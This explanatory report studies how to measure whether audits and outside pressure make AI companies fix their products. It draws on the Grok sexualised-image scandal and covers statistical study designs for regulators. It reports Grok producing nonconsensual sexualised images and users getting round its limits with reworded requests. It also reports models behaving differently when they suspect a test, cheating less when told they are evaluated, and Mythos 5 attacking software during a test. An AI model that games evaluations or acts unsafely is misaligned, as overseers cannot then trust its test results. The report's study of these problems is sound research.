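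Daily counts would make the paywall easier to study. A craze usually fades over days, so a sharp drop within hours of the paywall would be good evidence that the paywall caused it. The size of the effect a few days later is much less certain. In an invented example, the daily number of sexualised images rises by 50,000 each day and reaches 300,000 on the day before a restriction. Two days later it is 60,000. If the earlier trend would have continued to 400,000, the restriction prevented 340,000 images that day. But if the craze had just peaked and the number would have fallen to 150,000 anyway, the restriction prevented only 90,000.

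Combining counts by different people would create a false trend. On 31 December the detection company Copyleaks estimated roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed, Indicator reports. Oh's count for 5–6 January was about a hundred times higher, at 6,700 an hour, but it included all sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images and came from a different stream.

### Repeating the requests

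Testers who send Grok their own requests decide how many to send, which avoids the problem of fading interest. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves in ordinary clothes and asked Grok to undress them or put them in provocative poses. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua reports that Grok fulfilled 45 of 55 requests (82%) on 14–16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, Grok had been warned that the person shown was vulnerable.

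In a later round, Grok fulfilled 29 of 43 requests (67%), while the OpenAI, Google and Meta systems refused comparable ones, according to Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*. With so few requests, a difference between rounds at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The rival systems show that a company can block such requests, but they are little help in estimating a background trend, because a system that already refuses everything cannot improve.

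The reporters also had no comparable baseline from before the restrictions. Reuters had earlier watched public requests on X for ten minutes and seen Grok fully comply with about 21 of 102, a figure rokosbas repeats in *When Grok Becomes A Liability*. The difference between that 21% and the later 82% doesn't show that the restrictions made Grok four times as compliant, because the earlier requests came from ordinary users of the public account and the later ones from reporters using the private chatbot.

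The restrictions clearly had some effect on Grok's public account. Conger and colleagues found in late January that the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* reports that in April NBC News found far fewer sexualised images than in January but documented dozens of new cases within a month. Some users got around the limits by asking for towels, sports bras or skintight costumes.

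### Users who moved elsewhere

A count of the public account's images misses anyone who switched to the app or the website. If a restriction stops 100 people from making images on X and 40 of them switch, the count shows a reduction of 100 people when the true reduction is 60. The people who switch may also make more explicit images, since AI Forensics describes those from Grok's own image tool as vastly more explicit than the ones on X.

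After the clothing ban, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found nudity or sexual activity in the overwhelming majority. Grok could therefore still make such material, but the analysis doesn't show how often it refused or how many of these users had come from X. Other users may have left Grok altogether. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) maps the technologies that people use to make intimate images of others without consent. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh says that the problem on X extends well beyond Grok.

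Moving the images out of public view may still have reduced the harm to victims. Bouchaud's figures imply that about 93% of mentions of Grok on X were replies under another person's post, so a woman could find the altered picture beneath her own photograph, where her friends and followers would see it too. They would see a privately made image only if someone shared it. A study of total harm would therefore need to measure how many images people made across all these tools, how explicit they were and how widely they spread.

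### Whether outsiders made xAI act

There is a strong case that outside pressure as a whole caused the restrictions. The feature was good for X's traffic, and X's head of product said on 6 January that engagement had reached a record. The news site 404 Media had reported in May 2025 that Grok would "remove her clothes" in public on X, yet users could still get it to do so in December. The company restricted the feature only after the outcry, and it restricted what people were complaining about.

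This evidence is weaker for the paywall than for the clothing ban. A paywall brings in money, and making fourteen times as many images must have raised xAI's computing costs, so the company might have introduced one anyway. The clothing ban applied to subscribers too, so the wish to sell subscriptions cannot explain it.

xAI's own account is that this was an "isolated" lapse and that it was urgently fixing its safeguards, according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). If so, staff might have made the repairs without any outcry, though the earlier report from May counts against this. Musk and X also put the responsibility on users who made illegal content. Some coverage quoted an apology from Grok, but a user had prompted the chatbot to write it, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok’s “apology*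 (2026) points out, so it is no evidence of the company's reasons.

### Which pressure mattered

The order of events rules out some possible causes. The national blocks and Ofcom's formal investigation came too late to have caused the paywall, unless X anticipated them, and St. Clair's lawsuit came after the clothing ban. California opened its investigation on the day of the ban, after the share of sexualised images had fallen.

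Of the earlier pressures, Ofcom's deadline of 9 January for X (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*) looks like a plausible cause of the paywall, but the timing is weak evidence. Every day from 2 to 9 January came within two days after some official action, so a paywall introduced on any of those days would have closely followed one. India's 72-hour deadline had passed days earlier without any restriction. Ofcom's January messages to X would be better evidence, but Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026) says it refused to release them because the law forbids it.

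Another possible cause of the restrictions was pressure from Apple, which privately told xAI in January that it might remove the Grok app from its App Store. This became public only in April, when NBC News obtained a letter from Apple to three US senators, so anyone explaining the restrictions in February from public information would have missed it. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple rejected a first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". Apple then accepted a new version of the X app but rejected the Grok app again with a warning, and approved it after further changes.

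Apple's repeated rejections are fairly direct evidence that it influenced the app, because xAI had to satisfy Apple's reviewers to get each update approved. They are weaker evidence that Apple influenced the paywall and the clothing ban, since the published accounts don't give the date of each rejection. Apple was also answering senators who had asked it to remove both apps, so it had reason to stress how firmly it had acted.

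These pressures were also not independent of each other. Apple contacted the developers after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage. If xAI acted because of Apple, and Apple acted because of the press, then xAI would not have acted if either had been absent, and it would make no sense to give each a percentage of the credit.

xAI put its strictest limits on Grok's public account on X, which may reflect pressure from regulators, who had the most power there. The European Union's Digital Services Act covers X but not Grok's app or website, and Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction. However, fear of bad publicity would have produced the same pattern, because the images were most visible on the public account. The promise to block images by location is stronger evidence of legal pressure, because it depended on whether local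 law prohibited them. Researchers could test that promise by sending identical requests from countries with different laws.

A smaller change at X is much easier to attribute to Ofcom. During its investigation, Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving that their owners were adults. Ofcom told X, which fixed the fault immediately, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The fault was specific, unrelated to the reports about Grok, and apparently not the subject of a public campaign.

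### The investigations in late 2026

Ofcom's investigation was still open as of its 14 October update, and Ofcom had made no finding against X. It had narrowed the investigation to illegal content and related complaints, partly because X had closed the gap in its age checks. Ofcom had planned to test X and Grok from its own accounts in February and March. If it publishes the results, they could show how well the restrictions worked a month or two later.

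The European Commission's investigation was also unresolved in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X had not assessed Grok in its three annual risk reports under the Act, and had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" in one of them. In March, people who say Grok altered their images filed a class action in California.

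## How to design a study when there are only a few companies

xAI restricted Grok within two weeks of the first news reports, while journalists, regulators and Apple were all pressing it at once, and nobody had arranged measurements that could separate their effects. A regulator that plans its study before it acts can do much better, but it still has very few companies to work with. METR lists twelve developers with published frameworks for severe risks, and the transparency index has never scored more than 14 companies. A single scandal or new model can shift the average of a group that small, and the usual statistical formulas, which assume larger samples, become unreliable.

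### What chance alone could produce

Researchers can replace those formulas with a *permutation test*. They begin by supposing that the audits had no effect at all. In that case each company would have changed by the same amount whether or not anyone audited it, so researchers can work out the result they would have seen for every other choice of companies. The p-value is the share of choices that give a result at least as strong as the real one. (It is one-sided here, because it counts only results that favour the audits.)

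| Invented figures | Change in failure rate |
|---|---|
| Company A, audited | −12 points |
| Company B, audited | −9 |
| Company C, audited | −5 |
| Company D, not audited | −6 |
| Company E, not audited | −2 |

The audited companies improved by 4.7 points more than the others on average. There are ten ways to pick three companies out of five:

5! ÷ (3! × 2!) = 10.

Only one of the other nine choices gives a bigger gap. If the auditors had picked A, B and D, the difference would have been 5.5 points. Two of the ten possible choices, counting the real one, therefore give a gap at least as big as the one observed, so the p-value is 0.2. If the audited companies had been the three that improved most, the p-value would have been 0.1, the lowest this study could produce. It could not have reached 0.05, the level researchers conventionally require, even if the audits had removed every fault.

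| Companies treated | Possible choices | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 of 13 | 13 | 0.077 |
| 4 of 8 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 6 of 13 | 1,716 | 0.0006 |

A study of 13 companies can't reach a p-value of 0.05 either if the regulator audits only one of them. Auditing six makes p-values well below 0.05 possible, but that doesn't guarantee a good chance of detecting an effect. Suppose the changes in failure rates vary across companies with a standard deviation of 5 points. With six companies audited and seven not, the audits would have to cut failure rates by 8 or 9 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

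The regulator can remove some of that variation by pairing similar companies and tossing a coin within each pair. Twelve companies in six pairs leave only 2⁶ = 64 possible assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.016. That limit is acceptable if the companies in each pair are alike.

All of this assumes that every choice of companies was equally likely, which is true only if the companies were chosen at random. The face-analysis auditors of 2018 chose their own targets, so the one-in-ten figure for their results assumes a random draw that didn't happen.

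### Repeated tests and several products

If a system fails 15% of the time in the long run, the failure rate measured on a 200-question test will typically be off by about 2.5 percentage points. Averaging four tests with fresh questions halves the error. Several tests before the audit also show whether the company was already improving. A regulator can avoid regression to the mean by picking its targets on one test and taking the baseline from another.

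Failure rates also drift for reasons unrelated to the choice of questions. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the company's ChatGPT. For a typical kind, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions and other adjustments may explain some of this. A study that tests once before an audit and once after could easily mistake ordinary drift for an effect of the audit.

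Testing many products per company helps less than it seems to, because products from the same company tend to change together. If n companies each have m products, and ρ is the correlation between changes in two products from the same company, the products are worth about as much as

n × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 12 companies, ten products each and a correlation of 0.5, the 120 products are worth about 22. Even an unlimited number of products would be worth only 24.

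That limit applies when the whole company is either audited or not. If auditors examine a random half of each company's products instead, each company serves as its own comparison, and anything that affects all its products equally cancels out. However, the audits may also affect the products that weren't audited. When the US workplace safety agency inspected one plant, injuries also fell at the company's other plants. Similarly, several AI products may run on the same model, so one repair would fix them all.

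Audit topics may be easier to keep separate than products. A regulator could randomly choose whether auditors examine a company's chatbot for bad medical advice, leaks of private data or help with fraud, and then measure all three at every company. Later tests of face-analysis products on gender and age suggested that repairs do not always spread from one task to another.

### Four designs

Auditors who plan to reach every company can **audit them in random order**, using the companies still waiting as the comparison group, as the unwarned server operators were after Heartbleed. Twelve companies audited in four groups of three can be ordered in 369,600 ways, which is more than enough for a permutation test. However, the comparison group shrinks with every round and disappears in the last, so this design measures the effects of an audit well over the first few months but poorly after two years.

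**Staggered rollout.** A regulator can phase in a rule the same way, for example by imposing a new testing duty on four companies in January, four in July and four the next January. Laws often start with the largest companies, which makes the first group unlike the rest, so the lottery should be held among companies of similar size. Researchers should compare each new group only with companies that are still waiting for the rule. If the January group is still improving in July, using it as the comparison for the July group would make the rule look less effective than it is.

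When there are only a few companies, auditors can randomize faults instead, by choosing at random which findings to publish first. Suppose they find 60 faults, report them all privately to the developers, and publish a random 30. Three months later the developers have fixed 18 of the published faults and 9 of the others. Under a permutation test, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 4% of the time. The test is valid even though many of the faults belong to the same few companies, because the auditors randomized individual faults rather than companies. Since the developers received private reports of all the faults, the comparison measures the extra effect of publicity.

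**Synthetic control.** Sometimes only one company receives the intervention, perhaps because a court ordered it, and no other company resembles it closely. A *synthetic control* is a weighted blend of other companies that followed the same path beforehand. Researchers choose weights w that are zero or more and add up to 1, and estimate the effect as

Y(treated company) − Σ w × Y(other company).

| Invented failure rates | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4, after the order |
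|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company under the court order | 20% | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Company B | 24% | 20% | 16% | 12% |
| Company C | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Half B and half C | 20% | 18% | 16% | 14% |

Neither B nor C alone tracked the company under the order, but an equal mixture of the two matched it exactly for three quarters. The company improved by 7 points, but the estimated effect of the order is 9 − 14 = −5 points. In practice, three quarters is too short a history to trust, because some mixture of a dozen companies will fit three numbers by luck. A mixture also can't match a company that was worse than all the others to begin with, and a court is likely to restrain just that kind of company.

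In the best-known use of synthetic control, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) combined five other states into a stand-in for California to study the tobacco-control programme that its voters approved in 1988. They repeated the calculation for each of 38 states without such a programme. California's result was the most extreme of the 39, which gives a p-value of 1 ÷ 39, or about 0.026. With 13 AI companies, the lowest possible p-value is 1 ÷ 13, or about 0.077, so a synthetic control can support other evidence but can hardly settle the question by itself.

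| Design | Who has to agree | What spillover does | Cost of withholding publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits in random order | The auditors, and the companies if the audit needs inside access that no law requires | Waiting companies learn from the first audits and improve early, which shrinks the estimate | Users may not hear about faults until the last round |
| Staggered rollout | The regulator or legislature that sets the dates | Waiting companies prepare for a duty they know is coming | Secrecy would defeat a disclosure rule, so the study has to live with the spillover |
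| Random publication of findings | The auditors, and developers whose contracts give them a say | Engineers fix unpublished faults while they are repairing published ones | Users stay exposed for longer to the faults that lost the draw |
| Synthetic control | Nobody, if outsiders can test the products | Companies in the blend improve too, which hides part of the effect | None, because the intervention is already public |

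Keeping a fault secret can harm many people. If a fault harms 50 users a week and publication would get it fixed at once, delaying publication by 13 weeks harms 650 people. Delay does much less harm when the fault is minor, especially as auditors often give developers some private notice anyway. A regulator should therefore decide before the lottery which faults are too dangerous to keep secret, and leave them out of the experiment.

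Publishing promptly also helps researchers measure the spillover. If the auditors draw their publication dates at random, researchers can estimate it from any sudden improvement among the waiting companies just after each date. With only a few dates the estimate will be rough, but it shows which way the main result is likely to be wrong.

California and the federal workplace safety agency have both chosen firms for inspection by lottery. Some companies will object that it is unfair to let chance decide who is audited first, but a lottery is harder to rig than an official's judgement.

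### Looking inside one case

Investigators can use process tracing to study a single repair at a single company, where none of these designs helps much. They look for evidence that fits one explanation and not its rivals. For an AI repair, the usual rival explanations are that the company had already planned it or that some other pressure prompted it.

| Evidence | If the audit caused the repair | If the company had already planned it |
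|---|---|---|
| Dated engineering records, such as bug reports, code changes and training logs | Work begins after the report arrives and uses the auditors' examples | Work begins before anyone at the company has heard of the audit |
| Earlier plans and budgets | The repair is missing or has a much later date | The repair is there, with roughly the date on which it happened |
| Release notes | They describe the fault that the auditors found | They describe a general upgrade |
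| Similar faults that the auditors missed | Still there after the repair | Gone as well |
| Minutes and messages | Staff discuss the audit when they decide | Staff discuss customers, rivals or a launch date |

Some of this evidence can rule out an explanation but does little to confirm its rival. If engineers began a repair months before the audit, as IBM's apparently did, the audit did not start it. But a repair that began after the audit could still have had another cause. Political scientists call this kind of check a *hoop test*, because an explanation has to pass through it to survive. The opposite kind of evidence is a *smoking gun*, which investigators often won't find even when the explanation is right, but would be surprised to find if the explanation were wrong.

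Bayes' rule gives the weight of each piece of evidence:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the evidence if the audit caused the repair ÷ chance of it otherwise).

Suppose auditors report that a chatbot reveals users' home addresses, and the company fixes the fault five weeks later. Before seeing any records, the investigators consider it equally likely that the audit caused the repair and that the company had already planned it. They then find a bug report, filed two days after the audit, that copies one of the auditors' questions word for word. They judge that they had a 60% chance of finding such a record if the audit caused the repair, and a 10% chance if the work was already planned. The evidence is six times likelier under the first explanation, so the odds go from 1 to 1 to 6 to 1, and the probability rises from 50% to

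6 ÷ (6 + 1) ≈ 86%.

The result depends heavily on the starting probability. If the investigators had thought the audit only 20% likely to be the cause, the same record would have raised the probability to 60%. If a thorough search had turned up no such record, the probability would have fallen from 50% to about 31%, because the odds would have been multiplied by (1 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or about 0.44.

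The result depends on the investigators' judgements, and investigators who already believe in audits can easily talk themselves into a ratio of 20. It helps if two people write down their ratios separately before anyone opens the files. They should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the company's communications staff copied the release notes from the bug report, for example, the notes add almost no further evidence.

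A bigger problem is that the company controls the archive. It can hand over the three messages that praise the auditors and leave out the plan from the previous spring. Investigators should ask for every record about the fault between two dates, including the automatic logs that staff have little reason to edit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to governance records, training processes and staff interviews for the audit itself, and the same access would also help investigators. Even with that access, the 86% is the probability that the audit caused this repair and doesn't measure how many people the repair protected.

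### Measures that are hard to game

A better study design is wasted if companies can improve their scores without improving their products. Air pollution monitoring in the United States illustrates the problem. Under clean-air rules, many official monitors ran only one day in six, on dates anyone could know in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compared those dates with the days in between, using satellite readings that did not depend on the monitors. Particle pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days. A six-day cycle falls on each day of the week in turn, so weekday traffic can't explain the difference. The gap was larger when a city was at greater risk of exceeding the federal limit, and cities also issued more pollution warnings on monitored days.

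The average gap was small, so we can't assume that gaming is always large. But the official monitors could not have detected the gap, because they ran only on the cleaner days.

A regulator can do the same with AI products through *unannounced re-tests*. It tests each product on a published date and again on random dates, through ordinary accounts that the company can't recognise. If the failure rate is 6% on the published dates and 10% on the others, the published figure understates how often the products fail.

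*Undisclosed questions* help reveal whether a company has trained its model on the test. The regulator writes a large pool of questions before the study, publishes some and keeps the rest secret. If failures fall by 10 points on the published questions and by 3 on the secret ones, most of the apparent progress is probably gaming. A question stops being secret once it is used, because the company can record whatever reaches its servers. Each round therefore needs new questions, drawn at random from the pool so that every round is about equally hard.

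The regulator should also require companies to keep *fixed versions* of their models. It can then put the same questions to the old and new versions on the same day, with the same people judging the answers, so that a change in the test isn't mistaken for a change in the product. As a related safeguard, Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit finding should lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer hold, with automated checks to catch changes between full audits.

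Tests *before and after safeguards* separate what a model can do from what the company lets users do with it. Without safeguards, the model refuses nothing. In an invented example, a model correctly answers 30% of a set of dangerous questions without safeguards and 6% with them. A year later, the figures are 60% without safeguards and 6% with them.

| Invented figures | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Share of dangerous answers blocked |
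|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 30% | 6% | 80% |
| After the audit | 60% | 6% | 90% |

The safeguards became much stronger but only kept pace with a more capable model, so someone who tested only the finished product would wrongly conclude that the audit achieved nothing. Test results without safeguards also matter for safety, because people find ways round safeguards and thieves may steal the model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies rarely reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for its o1 model, but Google's reports covered only the version with safeguards, and outside evaluators mostly had access only to that version.

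Finally, *incident data* record harm to people rather than answers to questions. The best sources are ones the company doesn't run, such as poison centres, hospitals and fraud hotlines. The regulator should divide the counts by how much people use the product, since a chatbot that doubles its users may double its incidents without becoming more dangerous. Publicity about an audit can also prompt more people to report harm, which makes a successful audit look like a failure. Serious incidents are rare, so incident data will seldom show an effect within a year.

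### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises tests may look safer in them than it is in use, even if the company has done nothing wrong. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. The study measures whether models can recognise tests when asked, and they may not consider the question unprompted.

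Developers report similar figures. Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classed at least 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Anthropic examined the internals of its Mythos 5.2 model during audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes these figures and objects that the company barely estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

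Rising test awareness is a bigger problem for a before-and-after study than constant test awareness. Suppose two companies' models each fail 20% of the time when they don't identify a prompt as a possible test and 5% of the time when they do, and these rates never change.

| Invented figures | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audited company: tests in which the model is suspicious | 20% | 60% | |
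| Audited company: measured failure rate | 17% | 11% | −6 points |
| Unaudited company: tests in which the model is suspicious | 20% | 40% | |
| Unaudited company: measured failure rate | 17% | 14% | −3 points |

Difference-in-differences would attribute a 3-point reduction to the audit, though neither model became safer for its users. The comparison is misleading because awareness of being tested doesn't rise equally in all models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months. Awareness can also fall, or at least become less visible. According to Forkast, a trade publication, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol voiced suspicions of being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5.

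There is experimental evidence that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes work by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, and adding such reasoning reduced it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), who work at those organisations, write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced alignment test results. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which two Anthropic models were told that they were in a test of behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7% in the newer model and from 57% to 53% in the older one. The newer model therefore cheated less than the older one by 23 percentage points when neither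 was told, and by 46 when both were.

Models don't always behave more safely in tests. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and telling it the wrong purpose made them worse. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, one model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others, but across the study as a whole awareness did not seem to affect outcomes systematically. Researchers therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a standard amount.

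In one such case, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic both found that Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, which had attacked a real developer's software during one of the institute's tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models detecting that they were being evaluated.

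This problem weakens bad results less than good ones. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), the institute's report on the incident, still advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, partly because the model often attacked even in cases where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

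To check good results, researchers need a test that is closer to real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. Models suspected a test about as rarely in these conversations as in ordinary use. For misbehaviour whose rate later changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, on the categories that both covered. But one kind of misbehaviour turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. Outsiders can run a rougher version on public collections of conversations. Its estimates are typically off by a factor of about 2.4, instead of 1.75, so outsiders would probably notice a tenfold improvement but miss a modest one.

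Li and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of awareness beside every safety result. A regulator should report this measure at both dates and include the comparison companies. If awareness rose most at the companies whose scores improved most, the improvement is suspect.

### A study protocol for a regulator

This protocol assumes twelve developers and 21 months. It measures the effect of a private audit first and the extra effect of publicity afterwards.

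1. **Secure access.** Obtain legal power to test products, require archived model versions and inspect engineering records. If a company refuses an audit, keep it in the group that the lottery gave it.
2. **Choose one main outcome.** Use the failure rate on undisclosed questions, asked without notice through ordinary accounts. Have people who don't know which companies have had an audit judge the answers.
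3. **Write down the analysis.** State the smallest effect worth finding and the chance of detecting it. Lodge a sealed copy with an independent body, so that companies can't study the plan.
4. **Measure the baseline.** Test every company monthly for six months, with fresh questions each time. Archive the model versions and collect existing plans for repairs.
5. **Draw lots.** Sort the companies into three bands of four by size, and randomly assign one from each band to each of four audit groups. Tell a company its date only when its turn comes.
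6. **Audit one group every three months.** Report all faults privately at once. Publish immediately any fault likely to cause serious injury, and record the exception.
7. **Keep testing everyone.** Continue the monthly tests at audited and waiting companies alike. At each date, also measure test awareness, results with and without safeguards, and incidents per million conversations.
8. **Randomise publicity.** In month 19, publish a random half of the faults that remain unfixed, keeping closely related faults together. Re-test all of them in month 21, then publish the rest.
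9. **Compare.** Set each audited group against the companies still waiting, and run a permutation test using only the orders that the lottery allowed. Repeat the calculation for a false audit date in the baseline period.
10. **Trace a sample of repairs.** Choose 20 at random, including some at companies that say the audit made no difference. Have two investigators record their probabilities separately.
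11. **Publish everything.** Release the results for every company and outcome, including those that show no effect, along with the original plan and a list of departures from it.
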